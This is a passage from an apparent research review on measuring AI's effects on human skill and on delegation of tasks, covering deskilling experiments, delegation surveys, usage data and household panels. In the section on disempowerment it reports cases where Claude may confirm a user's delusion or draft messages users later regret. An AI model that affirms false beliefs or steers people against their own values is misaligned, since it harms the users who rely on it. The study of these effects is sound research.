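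*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar difficulty, because participants decided for themselves whether to use AI. Those who used it on logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked for help. The study tested everyone before offering AI, which partly addresses the problem.

### Learning something new with AI

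An experiment on a completely new skill can rule out deskilling. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

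The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15% of the marks, although both the paper and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, give the gap as 17%. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, which makes sense because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. They also learned more even though 4 of the 26 ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI completed. On average, the AI group was not significantly faster.

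Shen and Tamkin watched the participants' screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. The groups that let the AI write all the code, gradually came to do so, or kept asking it to fix their errors had average quiz scores between 24% and 39%. The groups that asked it about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, had averages between 65% and 86%. Each group had only two to seven members, who chose their own approach, so these figures are useful for little more than deciding what to test next.

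In the first online pilot study for this experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, the researchers gave stricter instructions, and about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record screens and check that nobody cheated. If a baseline survey in 2027 relied on people's promises not to use AI, and more people cheated in a 2030 survey, unaided skill would seem to rise just as people became more dependent on AI.

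### From one session to years of use

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, and they say it is unknown whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task. The effect of ten years of use can't be estimated by adding up drops of 6 percentage points from ten-minute sessions. People may recover overnight, or learn when they need to practise alone. They may also fall further behind if each thing they fail to learn makes the next harder to learn.

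These experiments establish that AI can take away practice and lower scores soon afterwards. How much practice a person loses over several years depends on how they use AI and what else they do, which an hour-long experiment can't show.

Longer studies have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of them. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, those who practised maths with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. Barcaui found that students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a supervised test taken without it, and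 most of the gain was still there a week later.

Records from learning platforms cover longer periods. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on one such platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised ones. Someone with only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that the students were learning more.

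Competitive programming is another source of evidence, because the websites where people practise can also rate how well they compete. Fan reports that Yao analysed programmers' practice records and found that signs of reliance on AI were associated with smaller gains in skill among people who used AI as a substitute for their own work, but not among those who used it as a complement. The programmers chose how to practise, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the difference.

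Surveys of people's worries can't replace measurements of their skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Those fears could be well founded, or they could reflect news coverage of the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm to clinicians' performance comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for medicine. The evidence of short-term harm to students is stronger, but so is the evidence that the harm depends on how they use AI.

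### The stock-formation gap

Fan argues that the existing data can't show how years of AI use affect skill because they cover the wrong people or the wrong outcome. "Stock" refers to skills that people already have and use AI to apply, and "formation" to skills they are still acquiring. Both can apply to the same person, such as an experienced Python programmer who is still learning to use Trio.

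AI companies have records of millions of conversations, many of them probably with people who are using skills they already have. The records show what people asked for and what they got, but not what they could do alone. Experiments do measure unaided skill, mostly among learners, but with about a thousand participants at most. Fan calls this mismatch the stock-formation gap. It is a gap in what researchers measure, so nobody can have a stock-formation score of 12. The quantity that Fan wants to measure is simpler:

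change in unaided skill = unaided skill after a period of AI use − unaided skill before it

If a student solves 50 of 100 problems alone in September and 60 in June, the score has risen by 10. That could still be a bad result if the scores of similar students who used less AI rose by 20, so this measure needs a comparison group as much as the colonoscopy studies did.

Fan tried two analyses of existing data, and both failed in useful ways. In the first, Fan tried to sort 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using only the leading verb. Two people who read a sample of 100 full descriptions agreed well with each other, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the verb method was only 0.49. A verb such as "prepare" could describe work on a routine form or a difficult legal argument. Researchers who want to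 classify the tasks people hand over to AI will have to use the full text and check the results against human judgement.

The second analysis used the chatbot conversations and grades of 181 university students. They scored much higher on assignments, for which they could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. But the assignments also differed from the exams in format, timing and stakes, and students often do better on homework than in exams. Fan could not tell how much of the gap was due to AI. The sample was also too small to compare students who used AI in different ways.

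Both failures came from using data that others had collected for other purposes. Fan therefore proposes a study that would link consenting students' conversations to supervised tests on the same topics. The students would take tests before using AI, soon after, and again after a delay, including problems of a kind they hadn't seen. A separate experiment would randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Fan expects the effects in ordinary use to be less than half as large as in the short experiments, so the study would need thousands of students.

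The plan is good, but it would cover only students and take years. It would also miss any AI conversations the students didn't share, and the heaviest users may be the least willing to take part. A simpler approach already exists for working professionals.

### Routine checks on pilots

Pilots leave much of the flying to automation but must be able to take over when it fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a US rule that requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they are going to fly. Airlines also test pilots in simulators at regular intervals, which measures their skill rather than their recent practice.

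Research on pilots shows why a single score isn't enough. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised them, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. However, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. A test for radiologists should likewise measure each part of the job separately, because a radiologist may have become worse at finding suspicious spots but still judge them correctly when they are pointed out.

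A test given only once also can't show that skill was lost. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates how fast pilots forget from a figure it attributes to Casner and Schooler, that 38% of airline pilots failed basic awareness tasks. But the estimate depends on how many would have failed before they relied on the autopilot. If 30% would have, the pilots forgot far less than if 5% would have.

A simulator can give every pilot the same engine failure in every wave. The equivalent for endoscopists would be a stored set of colonoscopy videos in which experts have already located every growth they could find. If the detection rate on those videos fell, a change in patients couldn't be the reason. The test also wouldn't require any patient to go without AI. But the videos can't test how well an endoscopist handles the camera, and people may search harder when they know they're being tested.

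Measuring performance on ordinary working days without AI covers what the videos miss. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods with the AI switched off. Those periods would also give staff practice, so hospitals that have them may see less deskilling. A baseline should therefore record how much each person works without AI, along with their score on the stored cases and their results on ordinary days without AI. If an endoscopist does as well as ever on the videos but finds less on working days without AI, and her mix of patients hasn't changed, she has probably kept the skill but is paying less attention.

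## Delegation of tasks and decisions

People can stop using a skill without losing it. A manager who writes well may have an AI agent write all their letters, and a test of unaided writing would not show this. To measure delegation, researchers have to find out which tasks and decisions people hand over and how much control they keep.

### From asking to letting AI act

The table shows four levels of control, using the invented example of Elena, who needs home insurance.

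| Level | What Elena does | Who chooses the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Asks what a policy covers | Elena |
| 2. Recommendation | Asks which of three policies to buy, then decides | Elena, with the AI's advice |
| 3. Approval | Lets an agent pick a policy and fill in the forms, then clicks "approve" before it pays | The AI, unless Elena objects |
| 4. Unreviewed action | Lets an agent switch policies every year, and may notice when the payment changes | The AI |

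Elena still makes the decision at the first two levels, so a deference test can measure how far she follows the advice. From level 3 onwards, she delegates the decision. The level applies to one decision, not to Elena or the product, so she might let an agent switch her insurance but ask the same agent only for information about a medical treatment. She might also let it write a complaint to her insurer but decide herself whether to send it, so researchers should rate the task and the decision separately.

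Level 3 is the hardest to interpret, because people can approve after a careful review or by reflex. If Elena clicks "approve" after two seconds, she is practically at level 4. Researchers therefore need more detail about each case.

| What to record | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The most money, time or harm that a mistake could cost | Handing over ten playlists is not like handing over ten mortgages |
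| Reversibility | Whether the person could undo the result, and how long that would take | A wrong calendar entry takes seconds to fix, but nobody can unsend a letter |
| Time spent checking | Minutes spent on the AI's output, along with its length | It helps to tell a review from a reflex |
| Edits | Saved copies of the AI's version and the final one | They show what the person changed and whether the meaning changed |
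| Who did the task before | The person, a colleague, a paid professional, other software or nobody | AI may replace the person's own work, replace someone else's, or add something new |

Checking time is better evidence that someone didn't check than that they did. A 2,000-word report takes eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a person who approves it after 30 seconds can't have read all of it. A person who approves it after a long time may have left it open while doing something else.

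Some people already have more AI output than they can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Many had started building tools to keep track of the agents instead. Few workplaces use AI as heavily as an AI company does, but if others come to, asking people whether they "review" the AI's work will get vague answers. It would be better to ask what share of the output they opened and how they chose which parts to look at.

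### What US workers hand over

For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026. The respondents came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses, so they should resemble US workers more closely than online volunteers would. They answered questions about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records.

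Of these workers, 20% reported that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Respondents most often named data analysis (7.1% of respondents), while 5.7% named reading documents for work and 5.3% named record-keeping.

The question covers only one way of delegating to AI. It leaves out workers who now have AI write reports they used to write themselves, and workers who give AI a job that nobody did before. The share of workers who have handed over a whole task of any kind could therefore be well above 20%. The figure also doesn't measure how much work has moved to AI, because someone who has handed over one task counts the same as someone who has handed over eight. Because the question included the worker's team, five colleagues could all report the same change.

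The survey also asked how much workers edited the AI's outputs. They used 66% of outputs with at most minor edits, including 6% with no changes, and heavily reworked or redid 5%. Epoch AI asked about each task rather than each output, so drafting a quarterly report counts as much as drafting daily emails.

People's reports of how much they edited AI output can't show whether they checked it. Suppose two lawyers each have AI draft a contract. One spends an hour comparing the draft with her client's instructions and changes only a date. The other fills in his client's name and sends the draft off without checking it. Both would truthfully report minor edits.

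The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance, because changing one digit in a drug dose is a small edit that could save a life. If the share of lightly edited outputs rose from 66% to 80% by 2030, AI might have improved, or workers might have become less careful. Saved copies of the output before and after editing would show exactly what people changed, which they are unlikely to remember in full. But these copies would look much the same for the two lawyers, so researchers would also need to know how long each spent checking.

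Workers reported saving time on 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, and on 37% of those where it did only part. They may delegate more because they believe it saves time, whether or not it does. The programmers in METR's trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### Willingness to delegate over ten months

The Epoch AI survey covers one month. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, followed a panel of Americans through six waves, two months apart, from September 2024 to July 2025. The first wave had 1,007 participants and the last had 434, according to *From Creepiness to Delegation*, Ehrhardt's abstract for a conference talk.

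In every wave, participants rated how useful and creepy they found their favourite AI system and how much they trusted it. They also said how willing they were to let AI systems make decisions and whether they intended to delegate particular tasks. In the last wave, they reported how many tasks AI had completed for them, whether they intended to delegate more, and how AI had affected their skills.

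Ehrhardt compares each person's answers with that person's own average. Suppose Sam usually rates his trust in AI at 4 and one month rates it at 5. Ehrhardt tests whether, two months later, Sam tends to be more willing to delegate than usual. A simpler comparison between people would mostly show that trusting people are more willing to delegate. It wouldn't show what happens when someone's trust changes.

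Luther and Kimmerle, in *Handing over the Pen?*, used the first wave to study who is willing to delegate writing to AI. Participants rated on a four-point scale how much AI help they would want with eight personal and professional writing tasks. People who found AI trustworthy or humanlike wanted more help. Whether they considered it intelligent made no clear difference. The answers came from a single wave, so they can't show whether trust leads people to delegate or the reverse.

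Ehrhardt's abstract does not report whether willingness to delegate rose or fell over the ten months. It describes the tests but not their results, and IWM lists several analyses of the data as still in progress. The institute has promised to publish the anonymised data, so other researchers should eventually be able to find out themselves.

IWM recruited its panel through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only people who used AI or were open to using it soon. The panel therefore can't show whether people who had ruled out AI changed their minds. Those who stayed for all six waves may also have been keener on AI than those who left. The last questionnaire, IWM's *AI Trends_Wave6*, let participants choose their favourite AI from a list that included ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa, so a jump in someone's trust might only reflect a switch between products.

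### What people asked Claude to do

People can say they are willing to delegate without ever doing so, so it helps to look at what they do. Anthropic regularly samples conversations with its chatbot Claude and has an AI model sort them by how the user and Claude worked together. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Anthropic groups these with conversations in which the user mainly gives feedback on Claude's attempts, and calls both "automation". "Augmentation" covers conversations in which people learn something, improve a piece of work together with Claude, or ask it to check what they have done.

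*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) found that the share of conversations that were directive rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) reported that much of the rise had since reversed.

| Sample | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
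| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

A change in the AI model that sorted the conversations explains only part of the August rise. Anthropic concluded that people were still moving towards automation, but more slowly than the August figures had suggested. New features that made it easier to work on files together with Claude may have contributed to the fall.

In the next sample, from February 2026, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) found slightly more augmentation in chats than in November, which suggests less delegation. But on a separate measure of delegation, users had given Claude more autonomy in the same conversations.

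This is possible because the amount of back-and-forth is separate from the amount of freedom Claude is given. Someone who tells Claude to translate a paragraph gives one instruction and leaves it few choices, while someone who spends an afternoon building a website with Claude may send 30 messages and still let it make hundreds of design decisions. A later Anthropic report rated autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it lowest for outputs such as calculations and translations and high for websites, games and presentations.

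That report also found that delegation differs between products. Anthropic compared Claude Code, its programming agent, with its chat products. When people had a blog post or article written in chat, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session had a single human prompt. Most of the overall difference in autonomy came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work in Claude Code, and the rest came from differences in what they produced. Programming work has been moving out of the chat product, so a baseline that covers only chats could show more collaboration even while people delegate more overall.

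### Whether words and behaviour conflict

The Tübingen panel covers many of the same months as the 12-percentage-point rise in directive conversations. If the panel data turn out to show no change in willingness to delegate during 2025, people's answers might seem to contradict their behavior.

The directive share of Claude conversations can rise without any individual user becoming more directive, because the figure counts conversations and Claude's users change. For example, 100 people might each have ten conversations in January, with 270 of the 1,000 being directive. If they do the same in August, but 50 new users have another 500 conversations, of which 315 are directive, the overall share rises from 27% to 39% (585 of 1,500), although none of the original 100 people has changed. Real newcomers do seem to differ in this way. In the February 2026 sample, Anthropic found that people who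 had joined within the past six months gave Claude directive tasks more often than longer-standing users did.

The same person could delegate more without becoming more willing to. If Elena is happy to hand over any task that AI does well, she will hand over more tasks as AI gets good at more of them. Appel and colleagues considered better models, growing confidence among users and a changing user base as explanations for the rise in delegation, but could not tell how much each contributed.

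The two sources also measure different kinds of delegation. IWM asked people about letting AI make decisions, while a directive conversation may be a request to shorten an email. Claude's records show how little a user intervened during the conversation, but not whether the user checked the result afterwards. So the two sources don't conflict on the evidence so far, and they still wouldn't if willingness stayed flat while use rose.

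A proper test would compare people's survey answers with their own use of AI. Anthropic has built most of what this requires by linking about 9,700 users' survey answers to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. People who used Claude in more automated ways expected AI to be able to do more of their work and were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Overall, 68% reported learning more with AI, and heavy delegators were about as likely to report this as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that people can feel they are learning while losing skills. The respondents were fairly frequent Claude users, and only 12% were women. But if Anthropic added a question about willingness to delegate and surveyed the same people again, it could see whether the people who became more willing also began to delegate more.

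### Decisions that depend on personal values

A count of directive conversations does not distinguish a request to translate a menu from a request to write a message ending a marriage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations of the second kind among 1.5 million that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. It divides what it calls disempowerment into three categories: people come to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

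| Category | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude may lead the user to a false belief | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion potential | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to Claude | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

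The first category concerns what people believe, and the last two are forms of delegation. All three measure only the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely shows the user's values or what the user did next. For example, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to their sister may get exactly what they wanted to say.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each category as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Severe ratings were most common for reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. They were rarer for the other two categories, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases are included, handing over actions seems to have been the most common category. Sharma and colleagues analysed 13,172 such conversations, about 0.9% of the total, compared with 7,883 for value judgments and 7,200 for reality distortion.

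Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers started using Claude, so a baseline should include a separate rate for each subject.

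In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that a person had acted against their own values. For example, some users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell Claude.

The ratings are approximate. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it accepts a "moderate" rating where a human chose "mild", and the rates above depend on the boundary between those two levels.

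### A rising trend among rated conversations

*Who's in Charge?* also reports that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. This trend comes from a different dataset of more than 500,000 conversations in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers had no random sample from a year earlier, and Anthropic keeps these rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones.

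People who rate conversations differ from typical users, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations in one month. In 600, the user complains about a mistake, and in 20, or 2%, the user hands Claude a personal decision. A year later, Claude makes fewer mistakes, and only 100 users complain. If nothing else changes, users now rate 500 conversations a month, and the 20 with a personal decision make up 4%, so the measured rate has doubled even though people hand over no more decisions than before.

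Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility. They found that the rates rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole trend. But complaints about mistakes could have become rarer within a subject, users may have become more open about their problems, or the people who give feedback may have changed. Conversations rated moderate or severe also had a higher share of thumbs up than average, so if users became more willing to click thumbs up when they were pleased, these conversations would make up more of the sample.

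The increase roughly coincided with the release of the Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 models, but it built up over several months, which a release alone would not explain. The best independent evidence that the increase is real comes from the complete chat histories that Cheng and colleagues collected, which didn't depend on ratings. Among personal questions, these histories also showed a growing tendency to ask AI what to think or do, though they came from only 52 people. Some of the increase is probably real, but the rated conversations can't show how much.

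Anthropic could avoid the problem from now on by rating a random sample of conversations every month and keeping the totals after it deletes the text. The researchers have published their instructions for the AI model and their rating scales, so other AI companies could do the same.

### Comparing with the work a person would have done

None of these measures shows how much work the AI took over. Researchers would also need to know what the person would have done without the AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct this in *Offloading Score*.

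Their software records a person's keystrokes, clicks and screen while they work, and turns the recording into a list of steps. An AI model, GPT-5.2, picks out the steps in which the person used AI. For each one, it writes down the steps that an average person would have needed to get to the same point without AI. If the person took n steps and the reconstructed version has m, then:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

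Suppose a programmer builds a login page in 8 steps and uses AI in 2 of them. Without AI, each of those 2 would have taken 6 steps. The reconstructed version therefore has 18 steps, the 6 she did alone plus the 12 that replace the AI steps, and her score is (18 − 8) / 18, or 0.56. A score of 0 means that AI saved no steps, and a score close to 1 means that it saved nearly all of them.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher for the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 for the one-hour group and 0.308 for the four-hour group, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The one-hour group also used AI output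 directly more often (25.6% of labelled interactions, compared with 11.9%) and rejected it less often.

Two other measures, the share of the code that came from AI and the developers' ratings of their own mental effort, did not clearly distinguish the groups. The share of steps that involved AI, a much simpler measure, did. It was 16.4% for developers with one hour and 9.7% for developers with four. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reconstructing the missing work is better than counting the steps that involve AI.

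The score also depends heavily on how many human steps the model substitutes for each step done with AI. The developers in a hurry took 150 steps on average, about 25 of them with AI. A score of about 0.45 implies that the model replaced each of those 25 with roughly 6 human steps. If it had used 4, the score would have been 0.33, close to that of the developers who had plenty of time. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the substituted steps plausible. The scores also stayed similar when the researchers used a different AI model, but several models could all overestimate how long people take.

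The score compares people with an average person who knows how to do the job, so it counts even work they could not have done themselves as work they handed over. Eleven of the developers had moderate to high scores and still understood their code well, and five of those eleven had used AI for features they didn't know how to program. Without AI, these five might have studied for a week, hired someone or left the feature out, so there may be no missing work to reconstruct.

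Across all 40 developers, those with higher scores tended to answer questions about their own code slightly worse (a correlation of −0.145). Leaving out the cluster with high scores and good understanding strengthens the correlation to −0.440, but removing people who don't fit a pattern always makes the pattern look stronger.

The score is most informative when people and AI share the work, as these developers did, and becomes less useful as agents take over whole tasks. If someone gives an agent one instruction and it does what would have taken a person 50 steps, the score is 0.98, whether the agent sorted holiday photos or transferred a pension. At that level, the stakes and the chance of undoing a mistake matter far more than the number of steps saved.

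## Existing panels and test series

To describe a whole population, researchers need far more people than the 40 developers who tested the offloading score, and they need to collect data again in later years. Several organisations already work on this scale. Some ask people how often they use AI and what they think of it, and others test what people can do without help, but hardly anyone does both with the same people.

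### Surveys of AI use

Three repeated surveys track AI use in the United States. Pew Research Center's survey covers all adults, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* covers employees, and the Real-Time Population Survey covers working-age adults. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey to study AI at work.

| | Pew Research Center | Gallup | Real-Time Population Survey |
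|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | A non-profit research centre | A polling company | A group of economists |
| Chatbot or workplace AI questions since | 2023 | 2023 | August 2024 |
| People | US adults, 5,119 in February 2026 | US employees aged 18 and over, 23,717 in February 2026 | US adults aged 18 to 64, about 5,000 per wave |
| Source of the sample | A standing panel recruited at random | A standing panel recruited at random | A commercial online panel of about 15 million, with quotas to match the population |
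| Frequency | No fixed schedule | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Do the same people return? | Some do | Some do | Not by design |

All three show AI use rising. In the Real-Time Population Survey, employed people answer two questions, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and one about use outside work, and a yes to either counts them as users. People without a job answer a single question. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* puts the share of users at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup asks how often employees use AI in their role. By August 2026, 16% used it daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year.

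Figures from different surveys can't be combined into one trend. Three surveys collected data in February 2026. Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults used chatbots, and Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reported that half of employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year. The Real-Time Population Survey put generative AI use at 57.9% for that quarter, but it excludes people over 64, who probably use AI less, and "generative AI" covers more than chatbots. Comparing Pew's February figure with the Real-Time Population Survey's May figure would show a rise of about 13 percentage points in three months, while the Real-Time Population Survey alone shows a rise of 4 points.

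Measured AI adoption is much lower among firms than among individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data in which about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, about 41% of respondents were using generative AI for work in November 2025. A large employer counts as one firm however many of its staff use AI, and some people use AI at work even though their employer hasn't adopted it.

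### What these surveys leave out

None of this is enough to tell how much people rely on AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), for example, chatbot users say whether they ever use one to get medical advice, but not what they did with the advice. They rate their confidence in their ability to use chatbots, but aren't asked how often they expect a chatbot to be right. The only released question about accuracy goes to people who don't use chatbots, who can give distrust of the information as a reason for not using them. The released questions therefore can't distinguish a daily user who thinks a third of the answers are wrong from one who believes them all.

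Pew Research Center has not published all of its questions from that wave. Every survey of trust in AI could use one question from the wave, in which respondents write down, in a few words, the first type of AI that comes to mind. If more people name agents and fewer name chatbots in 2030, researchers will have some idea of how the meaning of "trust in AI" has changed.

The Real-Time Population Survey comes closest to measuring delegation. Since August 2025, workers have entered their job title and then seen the ten tasks that a US government database rates as most important for that job. They tick the tasks they regularly do, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. From these answers, Bick and colleagues calculate what share of the people who do a task use AI for it. The share was above 20% for two in five tasks, but did not exceed 70% for any task.

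So at least three in ten people do even the most affected tasks without regular help from AI. Researchers can therefore compare people who do similar work with and without it, although the two groups differ in other ways. Bick and colleagues also found that people whose jobs include tasks where AI is common were more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes some initial effort, after which people apply it more widely. If that is right, reliance could keep spreading within jobs even if AI stopped improving. But the survey doesn't distinguish between using AI to help with a task and handing the task over, so it counts a bookkeeper who asks AI to check her figures the same as one who lets it prepare the accounts.

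Company usage data exclude people who don't use AI, and they differ from survey data on what people use it for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with published data on conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4 in how much AI use they assigned to each task. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who edits a contract with ChatGPT would describe this as drafting a legal document, but software that sorts conversations usually has only the text and no record of the user's job. A baseline that starts with survey answers therefore can't continue with chat records, or vice versa.

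Gallup also asks about the effects of AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in mental effort. If people think as hard as before, they may be less likely to lose skills. But respondents are comparing the present with their memory of the past, and the developers in METR's study got an easier comparison wrong.

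Official statistics are likely to have some of the same gaps. The *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), from an expert group of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, recommends that household surveys share one definition of AI and ask only about conscious use. A shared definition would make countries easier to compare. Limiting questions to conscious use is reasonable, since people can't report what they didn't notice, but it leaves out anyone who acts on an AI-written answer without realising that AI wrote it.

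### Household panels

Household panels have followed the same people for years, often since long before chatbots existed. The German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP) is among the oldest. DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, has surveyed the same households every year since 1984 and adds new ones to keep the sample representative. *SOEP-Core* (Link, Ruland and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,239 interviews with adults in the main study's 2025 wave.

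More than 16,000 people in that wave answered a short scale of attitudes towards AI in work, healthcare and education. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues had developed the scale for surveys with limited space (*An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, 2025). The responses provide a large record of what people in Germany thought of AI in 2025. They don't show whether people followed AI advice or how accurate they expected AI to be, and people with a favourable attitude may hardly use AI at all.

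Gnambs, Griese and Zinn (2026) write in *The German Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* that large panels "have rarely addressed" how individuals use and judge AI. Their questionnaire describes particular applications of AI and asks whether people have heard of them, have used them, like them and intend to use them. Naming specific applications avoids some of the vagueness of asking about "AI". To save time, each person answers only some of the questions. If one third of respondents skips the questions on healthcare, another third skips those on education and the rest skip those on work, some people still answer both topics in every pair, so researchers can estimate how the topics are related.

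Data from such panels can take a long time to arrive. In 2026, a smaller sister study, the SOEP Innovation Sample, is collecting the words people associate with AI. Neyse, Nussberger and colleagues give the release date as about April 2029 in *AI*. By then, it will be too late for researchers to correct a poor question in the intervening waves. SOEP has applied for funding to collect data quarterly and deliver them faster, with a decision due in 2026.

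The Dutch LISS panel (2024) began in 2007 with households that Statistics Netherlands drew at random from the population register. People cannot sign themselves up, and households that could not otherwise take part get a computer and an internet connection. Members answer surveys every month. In September 2025, Krahmer used the panel to ask how people use chatbots for health questions (*AI chatbots for health related questions*, 2026).

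The study had only one wave, so it can't show a trend by itself. Its value comes from the panel's other surveys. Centerdata's *LISS panel* explains that researchers can link all the answers a member has given over the years. If people who asked chatbots about their health in 2025 turn out to see their doctor more often in 2027, their answers to the yearly health survey could show whether they already went more often in 2019. A new survey would have to rely on their memory.

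Another German study, the GESIS Panel, has included questions about knowledge of AI, use of it and attitudes towards it. Wagner, Donnay and Stier's *DigiVox* took these questions from an existing survey on digitalisation, so the two samples can be compared directly. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* collected more detailed answers about AI from its American sample than any of these panels have, but that was the sample's last wave.

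Understanding Society in the United Kingdom and the Understanding America Study have both tested some of their members' thinking skills. Understanding Society, run by the University of Essex, gave adults tests of memory, verbal fluency and number problems in 2011–13. Members of the Understanding America Study, run by the University of Southern California, take tests online. Scores from before chatbots are irreplaceable, but repeating an online test is risky because people at home can ask a chatbot for the answers, as some of Shen and Tamkin's pilot participants did.

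The German National Educational Panel Study (NEPS) comes closest to measuring both AI use and skill. It follows several groups, including adults and children who joined in grade 5, and tests them repeatedly. NEPS's *National Educational Panel Study calls for modules* describes repeated tests of digital skills in both groups, as well as plans to ask how often they use AI. In 2025 the study also invited outside researchers to propose questions about why people use AI, what they know about it and how much they trust it. If those questions go to people who also take supervised reading and maths tests, researchers could see whether the heaviest AI users improve less than others who started at the same level. They would still have to work out whether AI use caused any difference.

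### Skill tests from before wide AI use

The largest records of unaided skill come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. Its Survey of Adult Skills tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving in people aged 16 to 65. The second round covered about 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies between autumn 2022 and summer 2023. ChatGPT came out during this period, but few people could have gained or lost much skill by using it before they were tested. Participants took the test at home with an interviewer present, so they could not easily have used a chatbot.

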